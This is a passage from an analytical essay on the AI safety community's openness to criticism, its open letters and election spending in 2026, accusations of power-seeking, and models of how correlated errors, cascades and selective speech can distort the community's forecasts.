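The community receives a lot of criticism, which would be hard to explain if it forbade criticism. LessWrong hosted Ngo's essay and *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, which accuses the movement of inspiring the companies it fears. Effective altruists have also paid for criticism of themselves.

The volume of published criticism is a poor measure of how much people hold back. Suppose 40 members of a small community have a serious criticism and 20 publish theirs. Years later, 400 members have a serious criticism and 60 publish theirs. The amount of published criticism has tripled, but the share of critics who stay silent has risen from 50% to 85%.

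The people who publish criticism may be those with the least to lose. Ngo criticised OpenAI at length only after leaving it, and he told readers that the money and prestige he had gained there should make them more sceptical of him. A count of harsh essays would miss any that his former colleagues decided not to write.

People can also stay quiet for innocent reasons. One commenter searched YouTube and found far more talks by Ngo than by Scott Garrabrant, a respected theorist who had never worked at a lab, and took this as a sign that the community rewards lab careers. Another researcher replied that he disliked giving talks and had turned down many invitations.

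A better test would compare what lab employees published about their company before, during and after working there with what similar outsiders published about it. Private messages could also help, as the early geneticists' letters did, if members agreed to share them. Ngo has suggested checking whether the community invites each camp's strongest critics of the prevailing view to its gatherings. Organisers could check this from their guest lists.

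An anonymous survey would help find people who are afraid to speak. It would miss anyone whose beliefs have shifted in the way Kulveit describes, because they would have no hidden criticism to report. To detect such a shift, researchers would need to know what people said, before they took the job, would make them resign.

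## What changes when the community campaigns together?

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his shares would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but had told him in private that they were afraid.

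The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had endorsed a letter about the same danger, but the letter did not mention death or extinction. Its organisers wanted as many signatures as possible, and people who campaign together often say less than some of them believe.

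### From open letters to elections

The Future of Life Institute ran the first big public campaign in March 2023. Its open letter asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that over 30,000 people signed and that many specialists in AI policy objected strongly. The dispute exposed a split between people worried mostly about AI's present effects and those worried mostly about future systems.

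Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It proposed no remedy, and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again made a firm demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *Cheat sheet*, a card for volunteers who lobby American legislators, lists more than 695 scientists and notable figures behind the extinction statement and more than 136,000 signatures for the ban.

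The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its signatories, who worked at AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatories by 2 August. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. The breach had also shaken Sam Altman, whom Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

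The leaders of AI companies supported the one-sentence statement of 2023 and the letter of 2026, neither of which required them to do anything straight away.

By then the community was also spending heavily on the midterm elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a Higher Ground Institute guide that takes its figures from Transformer's tracker of campaign spending.

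| Faction | Main backers | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right, which opposes most AI regulation | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $27.9 million | Its main network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
| AI Safety, which wants binding rules for frontier labs | Anthropic, Amodei and Anthropic researchers | $44.4 million, including the populists' spending | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
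| AI Populists, who want to make AI money politically toxic | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Included above | All the candidates they opposed lost |

These totals are incomplete. They leave out lobbying, and the last reports to the election regulator were not due until 3 December. Leading the Future, the main pro-industry network, claimed in the spring to have raised $140 million, five times what the tracker shows the whole faction spending. It finished with more than $20 million unspent. Overheads, late reports and unpaid pledges could help explain the gap.

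The money's effect on the results is even less certain. The populists counted eleven defeats out of eleven, but two of their groups had opposed the same senator, so only ten people lost. Most of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that this makes the effect of the money hard to separate from that of the national swing to the Democrats. The safety faction's results followed party lines too. To estimate what the spending achieved, a researcher would have to compare these races with similar ones that attracted no AI money.

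Transformer's tracker counts safety advocates and populists as one "pro-safety" side. Gage separates them because the populists think the problem is who controls AI, rather than the technology itself. A researcher who fears AI will escape human control and a teachers' union that distrusts billionaires can oppose the same candidate for different reasons.

### What a joint statement shows and hides

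Many employees of a company can share an opinion without any of them knowing how common it is. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter against the US military's demands on AI companies. The letter said they were signing together because officials were trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

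Suppose 100 employees would each like a way to slow AI down, but each will say so only if at least 30 colleagues do. Nobody speaks, and each of them may conclude that nobody else is worried. If an organiser collects names in confidence and publishes the first 31 together, the other 69 can then speak up too, without anyone having changed their mind. An information cascade, in which people copy each other, would produce the same list of names. The hundred or so people who joined "Pacing the Frontier" in its first few days may therefore have been revealing an opinion they already held, or adopting one because it was popular.

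The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a count of signatures by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026). By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. People who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

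A signature also reveals little about how worried the signer is. A group of 1,000 people who each put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could sign a letter that says there is a "real risk". A group split evenly between estimates of 5% and 60% could sign the same letter, and a reader could not tell the two groups apart.

The wording of "Pacing the Frontier" leaves several such questions open.

| Wording | What a signatory accepts | What stays open |
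|---|---|---|
| "that outcome is not guaranteed" | AI may not make the world much better | Whether the alternative is disappointment or extinction |
| "there is a real risk" | AI may improve faster than people can control it | How likely that is |
| "may need the option to buy time" | A delay could become useful | When, for how long and who decides |
| "address emerging risks" | New dangers are appearing | Whether they are today's hacking or a future takeover |
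| "technical and governance tools" | Someone should prepare | A treaty, monitoring of chips or a voluntary agreement |
| "deliberately pace the frontier" | People should be able to control the speed | A small delay, a pause or a ban |

Signatories filled these gaps in different ways. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another signatory from OpenAI opposed stopping. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panic. John Schulman, now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,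 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause.

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed, but he thought "not guaranteed" was a strange way to describe experts who disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. He also thought "emerging risks" invited the public to think of present-day hacking while signatories could think of machines replacing humanity. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need the option to stop.

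Mowshowitz agreed that the vagueness was deliberate and that Soares's sentence was better, but he defended the final version. He thought that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures and that the letter said about as much as it could without losing important people. That is plausible, though nobody published the rejected drafts or the number of people who would have refused to sign them.

Vague wording lets opponents choose the strongest reading. The letter asks for tools and does not ask anyone to slow down now, yet some critics described it as a demand for a slowdown. Readers of Mowshowitz's post also disagreed about whether the letter would work. One compared the signatories to the physicists who signed a letter opposing nuclear weapons and had little influence on politicians. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said such letters are useful because officials know they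 are not experts and can cite a credible public signal to justify acting.

The volunteers' card shows how a statement can lose its detail when campaigners use it. It lists the signature counts under "key stats to drop", next to the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. One person's guess appears in the same list as poll results, and a volunteer could repeat it to a legislator without knowing how the executive arrived at it.

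### How frank should campaigners be?

Members had been arguing about this for years. In 2023 people at Conjecture, an AI company, accused many others in the field of lying about how worried they were about AI. Habryka and Jimenez (2023) responded in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a written conversation on LessWrong, which Habryka runs. Olivia Jimenez had worked at Conjecture for about six months before moving to Washington, and the move had made her more sympathetic to people who work with governments.

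Jimenez was often tempted to mention AI takeover briefly and move on to terrorists or hostile states misusing AI, which was a real concern and closer to the policy she was recommending. A takeover takes a long time to explain, and she had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk. But she saw two drawbacks. Listeners might misunderstand what worried her most, and someone who talks calmly about balancing innovation and safety doesn't sound as if they think everybody might die. She called the second problem the "missing mood".

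Habryka sympathised with people who kept their explanations short, but he objected to people in Washington who recruited others worried about existential risk into important policy jobs, asked them to keep quiet about how strong their connections were, and punished those who talked. He said he had heard about this from several effective altruists there. He thought that after FTX the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. He feared a "McCarthy-esque immune reaction" once outsiders noticed how much power a close group with a shared ideology had gained.

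Some people had asked Jimenez to play down their friendship too. She disliked this, but she thought effective altruism's bad reputation was partly undeserved. Her compromise was that people could keep quiet about their affiliations if they answered direct questions honestly and did not ask others to hide anything. This is sensible because a listener who gets the wrong impression from a short explanation can correct it by asking another question, but not if the answer is evasive or everyone else has agreed not to tell.

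Habryka considered publishing an account of the network that named people and organisations. He said he had promised to keep too many secrets, and expected such a post to make him a lot of enemies. He and Jimenez were both glad that Politico had exposed some of the connections.

Gabriel Alfour took the argument for frankness much further. He created the lobbying plan of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. In Alfour (2026), *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, he criticises the community for avoiding plain talk about the danger for a decade. He writes that experts wrongly told him politicians could not bear to hear about extinction. ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 had supported its campaign. He thinks most lawmakers have never heard of the danger and that persuading them is the easiest step. The "spectre"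 is the community's habit of inventing cleverer projects, such as testing models or working on safety inside a lab, instead of telling people plainly.

The text those lawmakers signed, reproduced in the comments on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, is milder than Alfour's description suggests. It reports that scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction a global priority, without requiring signatories to agree. It does say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asks Britain to keep its existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI, and does not mention a ban. Even a campaign built on plain speaking relied on a minimal claim that many people could accept.

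One reader counted 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The reader searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. For comparison, 33 MPs had recently signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots. The head of a French group that does similar work was more impressed, particularly by two debates in the Lords. Another reader asked how much effort each signature had taken. Knowing that would have made the number easier to judge.

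The results show that British lawmakers will listen to talk of extinction and sign something afterwards, but not that frankness works better than other approaches, because nobody briefed a similar group in more cautious terms. Alfour also has an interest in the answer, because ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* makes the same case for telling the truth while setting out what the organisation could do with $50 million a year.

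Some supporters of incremental messages aren't trying to hide anything. The reader who counted MPs thought that better testing and more support for Britain's AI Security Institute might achieve as much as demanding a ban. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, objects to opening with catastrophe. It cites a poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if these slowed development, and asks why governments have done so little in response. The organisers of a call for international "red lines" on AI chose not to centre it on extinction, because most heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign. They used the phrase "losing meaningful human control" instead.

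People also disagree about who should campaign. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* sides with organisers who want a mass movement that includes people worried about jobs, children and data centres. In it, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will write AI laws anyway, and that those laws will reflect whichever groups get involved. The commentator Anton Leicht replies that a broad movement could drop extinction risk altogether and waste the community's best asset, its credibility as a source of expertise. Both could be right, since the election alliance with the populists won votes in Congress for some kind of regulation, but those members of Congress may have priorities other than preventing an AI takeover.

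Campaigners who speak too freely can lose their jobs. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He regretted the language and said he had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. An organisation has good reason not to employ a spokesman who talks like that, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would treat an unwelcome argument.

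### Why outsiders suspect a bid for power

In 2024 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community was unusually "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to act in ways that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire and fund people who share their worries, and try to shape the values of AI systems. He gave three reasons. Members judge actions by their consequences, and power helps to bring about almost any outcome. They believe that time is short and that nobody else will act. They have also focused on winning over elites.

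Ngo did not think this made the strategies wrong, since every campaign needs some power. But he warned that the rest of the world resists people who seem to be accumulating power. Transformer quotes him as saying that outsiders find it hard "to know how much to trust stated motivations", because selfless and selfish people may do the same things. He recommended informing the public, building institutions that prevent anyone from gaining too much control, and giving up the idea that it is one's own job to ensure everything goes well.

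Some readers thought the obvious problem was that he worked at OpenAI. They said the company was trying to build the most powerful technology in history and would benefit if safety advocates had less influence. They didn't accuse him of writing on its behalf, but they wanted him to disclose the connection at the top, and he added a note. His later account of his years at OpenAI makes their complaint look reasonable.

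Another reader asked how Ngo knew that the community sought power more than the Sierra Club, an environmental group, or the Fabian Society, which promotes socialism in Britain. Ngo answered that he had said "most" advocacy groups and that the reader was demanding unusual rigour. The reader had a point, because Ngo's claim was comparative and he had made no comparison, but the argument that power-seeking provokes resistance doesn't depend on that claim.

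Habryka objected that there was no single community. His organisation could not get grants from Open Philanthropy, and he saw it as trying to inform people rather than gain control. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling a Muslim neighbour that he has nothing to do with the Baptists. The differences look large from inside, but the two churches share friends, aims and many policies. Habryka also argued that someone who asks the US government to restrict AI does not gain power by doing so. That is true of most individuals, but advocates who then advise the regulator or test models for it do gain power, and Ngo thought most proposed rules would put safety people in that position.

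### The attack of September 2026

Two years later, events seemed to bear out Ngo's warning. After Coxon resigned and Amodei wrote an essay calling for slower development, Trump administration officials began to attack effective altruism by name. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission", and that another Pentagon official called its ideology dangerous. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax.

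The administration had reasons unrelated to the community's behavior. It feared losing ground to China and worried that slower AI development would bring down the stock market. One of Ngo's critics had made a similar point about environmentalists, arguing that they were always going to face a backlash because they wanted polluters to bear new costs. Effective altruism was also an easy target. In a 2024 survey of its members, about 70% leaned left, 69% were men and 75% were white.

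The attack may not have persuaded many people. Forlini cites a later poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that anti-AI feeling had grown since the attack began. Coxon's thread had 173 million views in the same month, so we can't use the poll to separate the effect of the attack from that of what provoked it.

Two investigations then accused opposite sides of running organised campaigns. To judge them, it helps to separate three things that look alike from a distance:

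- **Open coordination.** People plan together and say so. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise "Pacing the Frontier", and the letter's website named them.
- **Undisclosed coordination.** People plan together and hide it, as Habryka said some effective altruists in Washington did.
- **Shared belief.** People who have read the same arguments and worked in the same places react to an event in the same way, without a plan.

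The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) traced careers, donations and funders. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's two leaders, had used the EA Forum since 2015, spoken at an effective altruist conference and worked for the funder Longview Philanthropy. The other, Steven Adler, had donated to a political committee funded mostly by Anthropic. Anthropic had also donated to two members of Congress who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

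These connections are real and worth knowing, but we would expect them under all three explanations. Some are also weak. The article mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022 and Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024. The article also wrongly says that the letter called on the government to slow AI down. There is some evidence of preparation, since Anthropic argued in June, before the breach, that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development. But campaigners often have an argument ready when an event makes people listen. To show something more secret, the newspaper would have needed evidence of concealed messages, instructions or payments.

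Tyler Johnston studied critics of AI safety advocates in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by Model Republic. He founded the Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies, and had told Nolan in July that the letter was a warning people ought to heed. He collected more than 10,000 posts from X by keyword and identified dozens of critical accounts. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine existed before Coxon's resignation and rose sharply right after it.

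Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House, including those of Leading the Future and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund political campaigns against AI regulation. Johnston concluded that industry insiders and political groups had largely promoted the backlash. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, including some on the left who see fears about AI as industry hype.

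Johnston's evidence is stronger than Wang's on who spread the message, because he counted posts. But he searched for accounts that were already pushing the story, so he can't say what share of all the criticism came from them. Shared belief would also produce a sudden jump in posts after a thread that millions of people saw. He suspected that some tabloid articles had been planted, but his reason was how they looked. Groups like Leading the Future campaign openly against regulation, so much of what he found may be open coordination or agreement. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote the safety message and deserve scepticism.

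### Did campaigning change how members think?

There is good evidence that campaigning affects what members say in public. Organisers of the red-lines call admitted choosing words to win signatures, and Mowshowitz thinks the July letter was worded for the same reason. Coxon and Habryka describe people who were more open in private. Selective public statements could also bias the forecasts of people who rely on them.

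Some members, however, became more candid when they began to campaign publicly. According to Habryka, in the five years or so before 2023, the people working on AI policy were the ones who most strongly advised others to avoid the media and say less about existential risk, so as not to look like clowns. Many stopped listening to that advice after FTX collapsed, and the open letters of 2023 followed. Habryka offered a second explanation for the change, that ChatGPT had made the public willing to listen.

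What members think is harder to observe. *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* warns that the obvious ways of building a political bloc would ruin what is good about the rationalists' intellectual life. The warning comes from someone who wants such a bloc and had recently given money to a congressional candidate, so it is not just an excuse for avoiding politics. A commenter on *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* argues that LessWrong users are expected to say true things even when it hurts them, while politics requires some deception or at least silence. The commenter advises anyone doing political work to read LessWrong but never comment under their real name. If campaigners follow that advice, the forum's discussions will lose the people who know most about politics, even if nobody's standards change. Both warnings are predictions by people who know the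 community well, and neither is backed by measurements.

The arguments over the campaigns provide some direct evidence of members applying the old standards to their own side. Soares criticised the July letter as soon as it appeared, although he wanted it to succeed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-criticism agreement, published his revised probabilities for how AI might turn out and labelled them as guesses. Readers of Alfour's post checked his numbers, and Habryka publicly told him that an earlier ControlAI campaign about deepfakes had been misleading, which Alfour denied. These members were all well known or had little to lose, and nobody has counted how often such criticism happened before the campaigns.

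Alfour's post also contains an example of what the pessimists fear. If readers wanted to object that signing a statement isn't regulation, he advised them to consider why this was their first thought. He admitted the question was fair but treated it as a symptom of the avoidance he was describing. A campaigner who reasons like this can count every objection as further proof. Many readers did not accept this reasoning, and one told him his critics were his allies.

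There is even less evidence about the effects of the September attack. It can't have caused the secrecy that Habryka described, which existed at least three years earlier. Critics singled out METR, among others, so if the attack made members more protective of one another, they should have become less willing to criticise METR in public after 8 September, even if they had no grant or job at stake. Members may also have had less time for criticism of any kind in such a busy month. A researcher could account for this by comparing criticism of METR with criticism of organisations that nobody attacked, using old comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

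## How could growth make forecasts less reliable?

People outside the AI safety community mostly know its forecasts from what members say in public. When a thousand members say much the same thing, their agreement may be no better evidence than the opinions of three or four independent people, even though it looks much stronger. Members may share the same mistakes, copy each other, or keep quiet when their views are unwelcome, and growth could make any of these problems worse.

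### Shared errors

Averaging many forecasts works because mistakes partly cancel out. If one person's date for an AI milestone is too early and another's is too late, the average will often be closer to the truth than either, but averaging does not remove mistakes that everyone makes.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far forecasters' mistakes go in the same direction. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same ones. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and have no overall tendency to guess too early or too late. Each has an average squared error of σ², and every pair has the same error correlation. The average of their forecasts then has an expected squared error of:

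σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For independent forecasters ρ is 0, so this is just σ²/n. Comparing the two expressions gives the number of independent forecasters who would do equally well:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and can never exceed it. The values of ρ in this table are illustrative.

| Forecasters | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 |
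|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 3.33 |

If each forecaster typically misses a date by 10 years, the average of 100 independent forecasts will typically miss by 1 year. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.3, the average will typically miss by about 5.5 years, and adding 900 more forecasters will reduce the miss by only about three weeks. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly when sources share errors.

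Growth makes the average forecast less accurate only if ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, rises enough. In this example, the average of 20 forecasters at ρ = 0.1 is as accurate as that of about 7 independent ones, while the average of 1,000 at ρ = 0.3 is only as accurate as that of 3.3. The larger community's average would be less accurate even though the community would look far more authoritative.

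People's forecasting errors in AI safety could be correlated for several reasons. Newcomers take similar courses and learn the same arguments, and people who depend on the same funder have the same reason to avoid certain conclusions. Common training can also make each person more accurate, which may outweigh some extra correlation. In a large group, the squared error of the average forecast is about ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between people's errors and σ² is each person's expected squared error. A course that raised ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 would therefore have to cut each person's squared error by more than two-thirds to make the average forecast more accurate.

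Members may also rely on the same few AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3, but that is the limit as the number of models grows.

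Spiro's method probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. It calculates each model's error by subtracting the outcome, 1 for yes or 0 for no, from the model's probability. Two forecasters who gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors by this method, although neither had made a mistake.

Other tests use questions with definite right answers and still find that models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language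 Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors.

The evidence that AI has made human forecasters more alike is weaker. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared and found no sign that its release moved human forecasts towards the models' answers. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. People and models already had similar biases before ChatGPT. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. The comparison covers only five subjects, but the models may have learned these biases from human writing. If so, a second opinion from a model may just repeat a common human mistake.

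### Copying

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people can copy each other in an information cascade even if they are all sensible and want only to be right.

Suppose members of a community decide one at a time whether to endorse a claim, such as that AI will do most office work by a certain date. At first they think the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each member then gets a private piece of evidence that has a 70% chance of supporting the correct answer. Members can see what earlier members decided, but not why.

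1. The first member follows their own evidence.
2. The second member does the same if their evidence agrees with the first member's choice. If it disagrees, there is one piece of evidence on each side, so they toss a coin.
3. If the first two members made the same choice, the third copies them. Suppose both endorsed the claim but the third member's evidence is against it. That evidence cancels out the first member's. The second endorsement still counts for something, because it probably came from favourable evidence rather than a coin toss. The third member should therefore give the claim a probability of about 57% and endorse it.
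4. The fourth member knows that the third would have copied whatever their evidence was, so the third choice provides no new information. The fourth member is in the same position as the third and copies too, as does everyone after them.

If the first two members disagree, their choices cancel out and the third member starts again.

Now suppose the claim is true. The first member endorses it with probability 0.7. The second then does so with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 plus half of the remaining 0.3. Both therefore endorse it with probability 0.595. A similar calculation gives 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195, for both rejecting it. They disagree the rest of the time, which only restarts the process. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore:

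0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 25%

The result is the same if the claim is false. A single member would be wrong 30% of the time, so the cascade is a small improvement. But if three members voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong only 22% of the time. With 100 such voters, it would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. Growth doesn't help a cascade in this way, because in about 96% of cases the cascade has begun by the time four members have chosen, and later choices add no evidence.

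A well-informed leader can make this worse. If the first member's evidence is slightly better than the second's, the second copies the first, and the entire community relies on one person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it might be better for the best-informed people to choose last, though they find it hard to see how that would happen. In AI safety, newcomers often read famous researchers' forecasts before making their own.

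Cascades are also fragile, because thousands of people may have made the same choice on the evidence of only the first one or two. A public announcement slightly weaker than one member's private evidence can be enough to make people use their own judgement again. A community in a cascade may therefore change its mind suddenly after minor news.

The model assumes that members see each other's choices but not their reasons. If members published their evidence, later members could combine it and would eventually correct a mistake. Exact probabilities also help, since a member who says 57% reveals doubts that an endorsement would hide. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people generally reach the right answer when they can choose from a continuous range of actions. The community's old habit of giving probabilities and reasons should therefore protect it from cascades. Yes-or-no decisions,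 such as whether to sign an open letter or join a lab, are more vulnerable.

### Does discussion make groups less accurate?

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on social influence with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students guessed facts such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They answered each question five times and earned money for accurate guesses. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's guesses or nothing, depending on the question.

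Seeing other people's answers made the students more confident and their guesses more alike, but did not significantly improve the group's accuracy. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of guesses, which would mislead anyone who used that range as a guide.

Despite the paper's title, the groups' collective error fell slightly, partly because of the questions asked. Most guesses were too low, but a few enormous ones raised the average that students saw, so moving towards it could bring the low guesses closer to the truth. The experiment is better evidence that influence creates false confidence than that it makes a group less accurate.

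Influence can also improve a group's answers. Becker and Brackbill (2017) found that it reliably did so in decentralised networks, where everyone has the same number of contacts. This can happen if people who know more change their answers less, because the average then moves towards them. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) contrasts this with centralised networks, where a few people influence most of the others and the group's accuracy depends on those few. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect also depends on how people's first guesses are spread.

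The AI safety community's network is probably fairly centralised around a few well-known researchers and a small group of funders. If most newcomers copied the same five forecasters, the community's average forecast would depend more and more on those five. That would be an advantage if they were unusually accurate.

These experiments asked people for numbers, but researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that a field can sometimes make better decisions if its members share fewer results. He imagined four doctors who estimate the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the two who favour the new treatment will test it. Suppose it is better, but both tests go slightly badly by chance. If all four doctors share the results,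 even the most optimistic doctor's estimate falls to 46%, and nobody tests the treatment again. If she had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 56%, and she would have run another test.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Groups with fewer connections took longer but found the better treatment more often, because a run of bad luck did not discourage everyone at once.

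Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that this benefit depends heavily on Zollman's numbers. In his simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers and a new treatment that worked 52.5% of the time, the benefit disappeared. It also shrank as the group grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's success rates, a fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. A group arranged in a ring, where each researcher heard from only two neighbours, always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

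Limiting communication therefore helps mainly when a group is small, gets little data at a time and is comparing very similar options. Rosenstock and colleagues think other remedies are better, such as having some researchers keep testing unpopular ideas or requiring more evidence before anyone settles a question. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* similarly argues that groups benefit from keeping several possible solutions under consideration for a while, and that sparse networks are only one way to do this.

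Larger groups do better in these simulations because more researchers produce more data. The same should be true of AI safety research that tests existing models. It is less true of forecasts of an AI takeover, since a thousand new members may all read the same evidence without adding any. On such forecasts, a large community could be nearly as easy to mislead as a small one.

### Selective speech

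Even if members' beliefs are accurate, the public will get a false impression if some members speak and others don't. An illustrative calculation shows how large the effect could be.

The calculation uses log-odds because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2. Suppose members' beliefs about some risk follow a bell curve in log-odds, centred at 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two-thirds of members would then put the risk between 2.4% and 33%.

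Now suppose that only the more worried half speak. The average of the upper half of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations above the centre:

−2.2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = −1.0

This converts back to about 27%. If only the less worried half spoke, the average would be about 3%, even though nobody lied or changed their mind in either case.

Partial silence has a smaller effect. If 60% of the more worried half speak but only 20% of the less worried half do, the average public forecast is about 17%.

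A larger community would have the same bias, but its 27% would come from more people and so look better supported. Growth also brings in newcomers who know the community mainly through its public statements. In an extreme case, they might have no evidence of their own and form beliefs centred on 27%, with the same spread as before. If only the more worried half of these newcomers then spoke, their average would be about 55%. So when members speak selectively and newcomers copy what they hear, the community's actual beliefs can shift towards the biased impression given by its public statements.

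### Fear of crying wolf

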